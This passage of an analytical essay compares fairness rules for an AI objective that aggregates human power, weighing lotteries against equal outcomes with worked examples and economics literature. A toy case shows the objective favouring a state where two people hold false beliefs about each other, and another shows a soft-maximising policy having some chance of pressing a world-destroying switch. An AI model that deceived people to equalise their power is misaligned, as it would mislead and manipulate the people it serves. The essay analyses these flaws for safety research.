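A system that follows this objective would nevertheless often choose its victims at random. Heitzig and Potham have it maximise L softly. It picks action a with a probability proportional to

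(E[2^(−L(s′))])^(−βᵣ)

so better actions are more likely, but no action has a probability of zero. The parameter βᵣ sets how strictly the system maximises, and in the 2025 experiment it was 5. If the only options are to favour Ann or to favour Ben, their costs are equal and each has a probability of one half.

Heitzig and Potham use softness to limit the damage if the model of the world is wrong, or if their measure misses some aspect of power that strict maximisation would drive to a bad extreme. In 2025 they also wanted the system to explore. None of these reasons concerns fair chances, and a strictly maximising system with the same L would have no reason to randomise between Ann and Ben.

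Supporters of lotteries would like one effect of the soft policy, which is that it resembles a partial lottery when differences are tiny, though larger differences mostly settle who loses. If naming Ben would leave him with 0.01 bits and naming Ann would leave her with 0, ex post maximin always names Ben, but the soft policy with βᵣ at 5 names him with a probability of about 51%. When the difference is a whole bit, the soft policy picks the better option about 98% of the time.

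The policy differs from a fair draw because it assigns probabilities to actions rather than to people. If the system has two ways to favour Ann and one way to favour Ben, all equally good, each action has a probability of one third, and Ben loses two times out of three. Describing the same options in more detail could change his chances again. A fair draw gives each claimant the same chance, however many actions would carry out the result.

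Soft maximisation also randomises when nobody has a claim to a draw. If the split gave Ann and Ben 4 bits each, the system would still favour one of them outright about once in 47,000 decisions. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge a more serious case in a toy example where some switches destroy the world. Because βᵣ is finite, the system has a nonzero probability of pressing one. They suggest that the system could assume a low βᵣ when it evaluates its own future mistakes and use a higher one when it acts. That would make it safer and also move its choices between nearly equal victims further from even odds.

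### What the experiments and examples cover

There is little evidence so far about how the objective distributes power among people. The 2026 paper contains formal results on four decisions, each involving a single human: how many options to offer, when to ask for confirmation, whether to make binding commitments, and whether to leave a pause button or a destroy button enabled. For dividing resources, Heitzig and Potham offer a hypothesis in that paper, supported by algebra in the 2025 supplement for a case without uncertainty.

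One of the 2025 toy cases involves two people and shows a less desirable way to equalise power. Each person has one goal and can cooperate or defect. When each correctly predicts the other, one cooperates and the other defects. The defector then attains their goal for certain, and the cooperator does so with a probability of one third. If both cooperate, each succeeds with a probability of three quarters. Each would cooperate if they expected the other to defect, so the system prefers a state in which both falsely believe that the other will defect. Both maximin rules would also favour the equal result, so the problem isn't specific to L. A designer therefore can't rely on the aggregate to rule out deception. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour.

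The 2025 experiment placed a robot and one human in a small grid, with the human behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which cell the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This reasonably demonstrates that a system can help someone without knowing their goal, but it doesn't test the aggregation. With only one person, the sum over people has one term, and ξ and η affect the reward only through their product, which was 1.1. Many other pairs of values with the same product would have produced the same rewards, even though they represent quite different attitudes to inequality.

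Experiments in this area usually involve one person. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out that previous work on assistants that maximise empowerment assumed a single human in isolation. Their paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, is an earlier version of the one with the scheduling assistant. They study several people, but they use empowerment in an older sense, an agent's ability to control its environment, so their results don't test L or L′.

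In 2026, Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on scalable estimation and empirical validation, which doesn't seem to have appeared yet. In a different follow-up published in November, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) examine individual power for one human and don't combine power across people. They prove that when individual power is high, what happens must reveal at least a minimum amount of information about the person's goal. The reverse fails, because an interface that always delivers the wrong outcome can reveal the goal just as well. They don't claim that individual power, or either of the measures they compare it with, is a safe objective by itself.

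Their version also drops the requirement that every state lie in some goal. This is harmless for one person, but it would matter a great deal in L. Someone who can attain no goal then has a power of minus infinity, and 2^(−ξI) is infinite. If Ben had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending up in that position, the policy would count as infinitely bad whatever it did for everyone else, and the system could no longer distinguish that chance from a certainty. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham required the possible goals to cover every trajectory, partly to avoid such infinities. Anyone who tests the objective on a population will have to decide how to handle this, as well as choose ξ, η and ρ. Heitzig and Potham also call for independent red-teaming of the whole approach, in which outsiders deliberately try to make it fail.

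## Rules that combine fair chances with fair outcomes

A system that cares about both outcomes and chances should split its help when this wastes little, toss a coin when it can't split, and choose Ben as the loser only as a last resort. Neither maximin rule gives this ranking. Heitzig and Potham's L′ gives it once ξ is 2, but only because L′ counts an even chance of 10 bits as worth less than 1 bit to the person who has it. Other rules can give the same ranking while counting that chance as 5 bits.

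### A weighted sum of the two scores

The most direct way to have some of both is to give A a weight λ between 0 and 1 and B the remaining weight:

V = λA + (1 − λ)B

For Ann and Ben, the split scores 4, the coin 5λ and naming Ben 0. The system therefore prefers the coin to naming Ben if λ is above 0, and to the split only if λ is above 0.8. V also differs across all four ways in which Ann and Ben might lose 10 bits each. The shared 50% risk scores 5, separate risks score 2.5 + 2.5λ, a coin toss to choose the loser scores 5λ, and Ben's certain loss scores 0. This is the order Fleurbaey finds intuitive. Neither maximin rule produces it, because ex ante maximin scores the first three cases equally and ex post maximin scores the last two equally.

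Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler (1997), in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, wanted a measure that covers both the inequality of people's expected incomes and the expected inequality of their actual incomes. They point out that many standard measures of inequality can't express an average of the two, but that "min-of-means" measures can. A min-of-means measure is the lowest of several weighted averages over all combinations of person and realisation. V has this form, with a share λ of the weight staying on one person in every realisation and the rest going to whoever is worst off in each.

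In *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities*, Gajdos and Maurin (2004) show that a few reasonable assumptions rule out both purely ex ante and purely ex post evaluation, so an acceptable measure must lie strictly between them. They also give axioms for a weighted average of the lower and the higher of the two evaluations. Under maximin, the lower is always B and the higher is always A, so their weighted average is V.

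*Social Preferences under Risk* (Saito 2013) studies a person who has a stake in the result, such as a man who finds a single Super Bowl ticket and wonders whether to toss a coin for it with his brother. But one of its proofs is general enough to cover maximin.

1. If one option has at least as high an A and at least as high a B as another, it is at least as good. Only the two scores therefore matter.
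2. Suppose we mix two options, in the same proportion, with a third that gives everyone the same sure amount. This shouldn't change which of the two is better, because the third option favours nobody.
3. Such a mixture moves both A and B towards the sure amount in the same proportion. If we plot options with A on one axis and B on the other, the lines that join equally good options must then be straight and parallel.
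4. Parallel straight lines mean a fixed rate of exchange between A and B, which is a weighted sum.

The argument also assumes that the ranking is complete, consistent and continuous. Anyone who accepts these conditions, and ranks certain outcomes by maximin, has only λ left to choose. Saito's method for measuring this weight is easily adapted by asking how many bits each, for certain, would be exactly as good as the coin toss for 10 bits. If the answer is c, λ is c/5, so someone who answers 1 bit has a λ of 0.2.

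Other choices put further limits on λ:

| The system prefers | To | If λ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots, with nothing for the loser | Naming Ben, who keeps 0.01 bits | 0.002 |
| One loss among 1,000 people, chosen by lot | A 99% chance that all 1,000 lose | about 0.01 |
| Raising a million people from 4 bits to 5, at an independent one-in-a-million risk to each of losing everything | Leaving them at 4 | about 0.68 |
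| The coin toss between Ann and Ben | The split of 4 bits each | 0.8 |

A small λ is enough to correct the first two verdicts of ex post maximin. The third needs a large λ, and the larger the population, the larger λ must be. Among ten million people, someone will almost certainly lose everything, so B is close to 0, the improvement scores about 5λ, and λ again has to be above 0.8. The weighted sum then gives about the same score to a one-in-a-million risk to each of ten million people as to a coin toss that is certain to ruin one of two. If a designer sets λ low enough for the system to choose the split for Ann and Ben, the system will also reject the improvement for the ten million.

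The weighted sum also keeps a fault of ex ante maximin. When the system can help only one person, B is 0 whatever the odds, so the choice depends only on A. Ben therefore still gets the better chance when his prize is smaller than Ann's.

A compromise between the rules also violates both principles that divide them, though each less often. With λ at ½, the system chooses a split of 3 bits each over the coin, although the coin is better for both people before the toss. It also chooses the coin over a split of 2 bits each, although the split gives a better result by the system's own standard however the coin lands. *Stochastic Expected Inequity-Averse Choice* (2021) finds that people who follow Saito's model and randomise deliberately can violate first-order stochastic dominance, the requirement that better odds of better results count as an improvement. It also finds that concern for fair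 chances can reverse their preferences.

### Fair draws only between tied options

A second approach ranks options by B and uses A only to break ties. The split ranks first because its B is 4, while the coin and naming Ben both have a B of 0. The coin ranks above naming Ben because its A is 5 instead of 0. This gives the desired order without requiring a choice of weight, and the system never accepts a worse outcome for the sake of a fair chance.

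The drawback is that a fair chance matters only when there is an exact tie, so the system still names Ben if that would leave him 0.01 bits more than the loser of a draw. Exact ties are rare when a program estimates power from data, so in practice the system would hardly ever draw lots.

A designer might therefore treat scores as tied when they differ by no more than half a bit, but near ties can lead in a circle. Take three options:

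| Option | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 0 |
| Y | 3 | 0.4 |
| Z | 1 | 0.8 |

X and Y are tied on B, so X wins because it has the higher A. Y and Z are also tied on B, so Y wins on A. But Z beats X because its B score is 0.8 bits higher, which is too large a gap to count as a tie. To avoid this cycle, the system could find the highest B among all available options, keep every option within half a bit of it, and choose the one with the highest A. It would then choose X from X and Y, but Y if Z were also available, even though it wouldn't choose Z. Someone could therefore change who gets help by adding an option that the system wouldn't choose.

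### A floor under each person's expected power

The system could also guarantee everyone a minimum prospect and do its best for the worst off within that limit:

maximise B, subject to E[pᵢ] ≥ f for every person i

For Ann and Ben, the split meets any floor up to 4 bits, so the system chooses it. To meet a higher floor, the system must sometimes toss the coin instead. If it does so with probability t, each person expects 4 + t bits and B is 4(1 − t). A floor of 4.5 bits requires t = ½, which lowers B from 4 to 2. A floor of 5 bits requires the system to always toss the coin, and no policy meets a higher floor. Setting the floor as a share of the highest attainable A ensures that some policy can meet it. Here, a floor of 80% is 4 bits, which the split meets, and a floor of 90% is 4.5 bits, which requires t = ½.

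If the split isn't available, any floor above 0 stops the system from naming Ben outright, but it doesn't ensure a fair draw. With a floor of 1 bit, a draw that gives Ben a 10% chance is as good as a fair coin, because B is 0 for both. The system would also need A as a tie-breaker.

A floor on prospects can also make the worst outcome worse. Suppose there are two goods, worth 9 and 1 bits to Ann and 6 and 4 bits to Ben. Without a floor, ex post maximin gives Ann the first good and Ben the second, so Ann has 9 bits and Ben has 4. Now suppose a floor requires that each of them expect at least 5. The system could give each person one good and toss a coin for who gets the first, which has a B of 2.5. It can do better by keeping the original allocation with a probability of five sixths and otherwise giving Ben both goods, which leaves Ann with nothing. Ben then expects exactly 5 bits, 1 more than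 without the floor, while Ann expects 7.5 and B is about 3.3.

Babaioff and Grofman (2026), in *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization*, found the same difficulty with a related rule. The rule requires proportionality, which means that each of n people expects at least 1/n of their value for all the goods. Among the lotteries that meet this requirement, it picks one that minimises the sum of the variances in people's results. With 11 identical goods and two people, it gives each person five goods and randomises only who gets the last one.

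This works well when everyone values the goods alike. Babaioff and Grofman prove that each person then gets at least four sevenths of their maximin share, which is the most they could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods into one bundle per person and taking the worst. When there are only two people, each always gets the full share. But when valuations differ, the rule can give both goods to the same person. In the example above, it picks the lottery that sometimes leaves Ann with nothing, because that lottery has a total variance of 16.25 and the toss for the first good has 17. Several similar rules fail in the same way, including one that minimises the largest variance anyone faces.

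### Epstein and Segal's quadratic rule

Epstein and Segal kept Harsanyi's respect for people's prospects and replaced independence with two other conditions. The first, mixture symmetry, is weaker than independence. If options A and B are equally good for society, choosing A with probability ⅓ and B with probability ⅔ is as good as choosing them with those probabilities swapped, and the same holds for any other probabilities. The second condition, randomisation preference, contradicts independence. It makes an even draw between A and B strictly better than either if somebody prefers A and somebody else prefers B.

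Together with continuity and the Pareto principle, these conditions imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. If we use expected power u as the utility, a simple version for two people is

W = θ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂

where θ is at least 0 and below 1. At θ = 1, W would be the square of the total, and the rule would be utilitarian. The same W also rises with the average of people's prospects and falls with the variance between them.

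The coin scores 50(1 + θ), the split 32(1 + θ) and naming Ben 100θ, so the coin always comes first. The split beats naming Ben only if θ is below about 0.47, because the total also counts toward the score.

The quadratic rule handles unequal prizes better than ex ante maximin. If Ann would get 10 bits and Ben 5, the quadratic rule never improves Ben's odds just because he has less to gain. It gives them equal chances when θ is 0, gives Ann a 60% chance when θ is 0.2, and always helps Ann once θ reaches 0.5.

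However, W uses only expected power, so it gives the same score to a shared risk and a coin toss to choose the loser. It combines fair chances with a concern for the total, not with fair outcomes. Chew and Sagi (2012), in *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, address this by taking a measure of inequality in average allocations and adding a quadratic term for how people's outcomes vary together. Their measure can rank a shared risk above a coin toss to choose the loser, and can also rank a lottery above an unfair allocation.

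### What a concern for chances costs

All four rules break the independence axiom. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) shows that even a weak concern for fair chances requires this. The paper considers only fair coin tosses and a person, "me", who chooses for "me" and "you". Suppose I like (8, 5) at least as much as (7, 7), where my payoff comes first. I may still prefer a toss between (1000, 0) and (7, 7) to a toss between (1000, 0) and (8, 5), because you do badly in both tosses if the coin lands on (1000, 0). Independence forbids this preference because the tosses differ only in whether they include (7, 7) or (8, 5), so I should rank them as I rank those two outcomes.

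The weighted sum has the same pattern. It ranks (4, 4) above (3, 10) for every λ, because A and B are both 4 for the first and both 3 for the second. A fair coin toss between (4, 4) and (10, 0) has an A of 2 and a B of 2, while one between (3, 10) and (10, 0) has an A of 5 and a B of 1.5. The second toss ranks higher if λ is above one seventh. For a smaller λ, replacing the 3 with a number close enough to 4 also reverses the ranking.

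Fudenberg and Levine's result rests on such weak assumptions that a designer can't avoid it by choosing a different formula. The designer must either include fairness in the description of outcomes, as Broome proposed, or accept a violation of the independence axiom. A system that violates the axiom must also remember what chances people have had, or its rule will favor rerunning lotteries that have already been decided.

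Their other result is that no rule based only on each person's expected utility, such as ex ante maximin or the quadratic rule, can be ex post fair. They call a preference ex post fair if, in at least some cases, it favours a toss in which both people do well or badly together over a toss in which one does well and the other badly. A rule can combine fair chances with fair outcomes, but then the value of a risk to one person depends on how the others fare.

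That dependence can be unwelcome. When Ann and Ben had 4 bits each and Ann could exchange hers for an even chance of 10 or 0, ex post maximin ruled out the exchange. The weighted sum also rules it out for every λ below 1, because A stays at 4 and B falls to 2, so V falls from 4 to 2 + 2λ. It would do so even if Ann's chance of losing were one in a thousand. Giving more weight to people's prospects doesn't help her, because the lowest prospect is Ben's and her gamble doesn't change it.

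### How much of both is attainable

In some problems, one policy can do as well as possible both ex ante and ex post. One example is placing a facility on a line when people may lie about where they live. Policies are compared by a ratio, where 1 means doing as well as if the system knew everyone's true location. The best possible ratio is 1 ex ante and 1.5 ex post. A coin toss between the two ends achieves the first but not the second. A mechanism by Procaccia and Tennenholtz achieves both by choosing each end with probability ¼ and the midpoint with probability ½. Its ex ante ratio is 1 because the people at the two ends expect to be half the line's length from the facility, as they would with the coin toss, and nobody between them expects to be further away. It also halves the chance that the facility is placed at an end.

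Barak and Talgam-Cohen show that the problem gets harder in more dimensions. In the plane, their mechanism rotates the map at random, draws the smallest box around the reported locations and chooses one of its corners by a suitable lottery. Its ex ante ratio is at most 1.598, while no truthful mechanism can guarantee an ex post ratio below 1.605. The ex ante aim is therefore provably easier, but these bounds leave open by how much, since the best ex ante ratio could be as low as 1.09 and the best ex post ratio as high as 2.

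Both ratios approach 2 as the number of dimensions grows. Always putting the facility at one fixed person's location already achieves a ratio of 2, so randomising no longer improves the worst case by either measure. If people's needs differ in many respects and the system has to rely on what they report, the choice between ex ante and ex post may matter less than the loss from having to use a rule that gives people no reason to lie.

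When the goods themselves are uncertain, a division that is fair ex ante can be very unfair ex post. In an example from *Fair Division of Lotteries*, Tina wants tuna and Sam wants salmon, and they must divide three fishing grounds before they know what the grounds will yield. Two of them yield 5 tons of each fish. The third has a 1% chance of 1,000 tons of tuna, an independent 1% chance of 1,000 tons of salmon, and otherwise yields nothing.

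| Allocation | Probability that nobody envies the other afterwards | A, in tons | B, in tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tina gets both known grounds, Sam the third | 0.0099 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Tina gets one known ground, Sam the other two | 0.99 | 5 | 5 |

The first allocation gives each of them an expected 10 tons, so neither has reason to envy the other beforehand, but Sam will almost certainly catch nothing. Under the second, Tina has reason to envy Sam beforehand, but both will probably end up with 5 tons. A system that uses the weighted sum chooses the first allocation if λ is above about 0.495, so a designer who set λ at ½ as a neutral compromise would leave Sam with nothing 99 times in 100.

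The conflict depends on the rare, enormous catch. *Fair Division of Lotteries* also considers yields that follow Poisson distributions, a standard model for counts such as daily catches. It proves that if each ground has the same distribution for everyone, an allocation that is envy-free in expectation also has the best chance of being envy-free afterwards. This holds for any number of people, provided such an allocation exists. The choice of rule therefore matters less when everyone's prospects consist of many small, independent gains, but permanent disempowerment is more like the third fishing ground.

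Researchers who study how to divide indivisible goods by lottery often look for "best of both worlds" results, which combine exact fairness in expectation with approximate fairness in every possible outcome. Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, proved that a lottery can always be free of envy beforehand while every allocation it might produce is envy-free up to one good, meaning that removing one suitable item from the envied person's bundle would eliminate any envy. They give an efficient algorithm for finding such a lottery, but also prove that it can't always be Pareto optimal beforehand, so some other lottery may improve one person's prospects without harming anyone else's.

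"Up to one good" is a weak guarantee when a single item matters most. If the 10 bits come from one indivisible item, giving it to Ann outright already satisfies the ex post condition, because Ben's envy disappears once we remove that item. The ex ante condition still requires a fair coin toss, but the two conditions together do not protect the loser from having 0 bits. These results are more useful for a system that divides many modest resources than for one that decides who will have any power at all.

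*Randomized Online Fair Division* reports that if goods arrive one at a time and the system has to give each away immediately, no algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of even this approximate fairness in every outcome. On average over outcomes, the guaranteed fraction is at most (n + 1)/(2n) for n people, which is 75% for two people and approaches 50% as n grows. If the envy has to disappear whichever item we remove, the guaranteed fraction is 0.

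A milder aim is for each person to come close to a 1/n share of the value of all the goods after we add one good that they missed. For large populations, the paper's algorithm for coordinating draws achieves, on average, at least about 38% of that share while keeping exact fairness in expectation. With a separate draw for every good, this average shrinks towards 0 as the population grows.

### How people share chances

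Saito expects most people to give some weight to both kinds of fairness, and uses an experiment by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni to support the model. They asked 60 subjects to choose between receiving one euro, donating one euro to the Red Cross, and an even chance of either. A quarter chose the even chance. Under expected utility, only someone exactly indifferent between keeping the euro and donating it would be willing to choose the even chance. Fudenberg and Levine cite further experiments, including work by Krawczyk and Le Lec, as evidence that people care about fair chances.

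Saito also calculates how much weight on chances such a choice requires. In his model, a person's utility is their own payoff, minus α times the amount by which the other person is ahead, minus β times the amount by which they are ahead themselves. If α is greater than β, someone who can divide the chance of winning a prize shares it equally when the weight on chances is at least

(1 + α − β) / (α + β)

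and otherwise keeps the whole chance. With α at 1 and β at 0.6, values that economists have assumed for 30% of the population, the threshold is 0.875. With α at 2, it is above 0.9.

These high figures don't show that an AI system should have a λ of about 0.9. The subjects gave up half of their own chance of a euro, so the weight had to be large enough to overcome self-interest. An impartial system gives up nothing of its own when it tosses a coin for Ann and Ben. The subjects also couldn't divide the euro, so their choices don't show whether they would have preferred a lottery to an equal split. To measure λ, an experimenter would ask people with no stake in the result to choose between a coin toss for two strangers and a sure split, and shrink the split until they switched.
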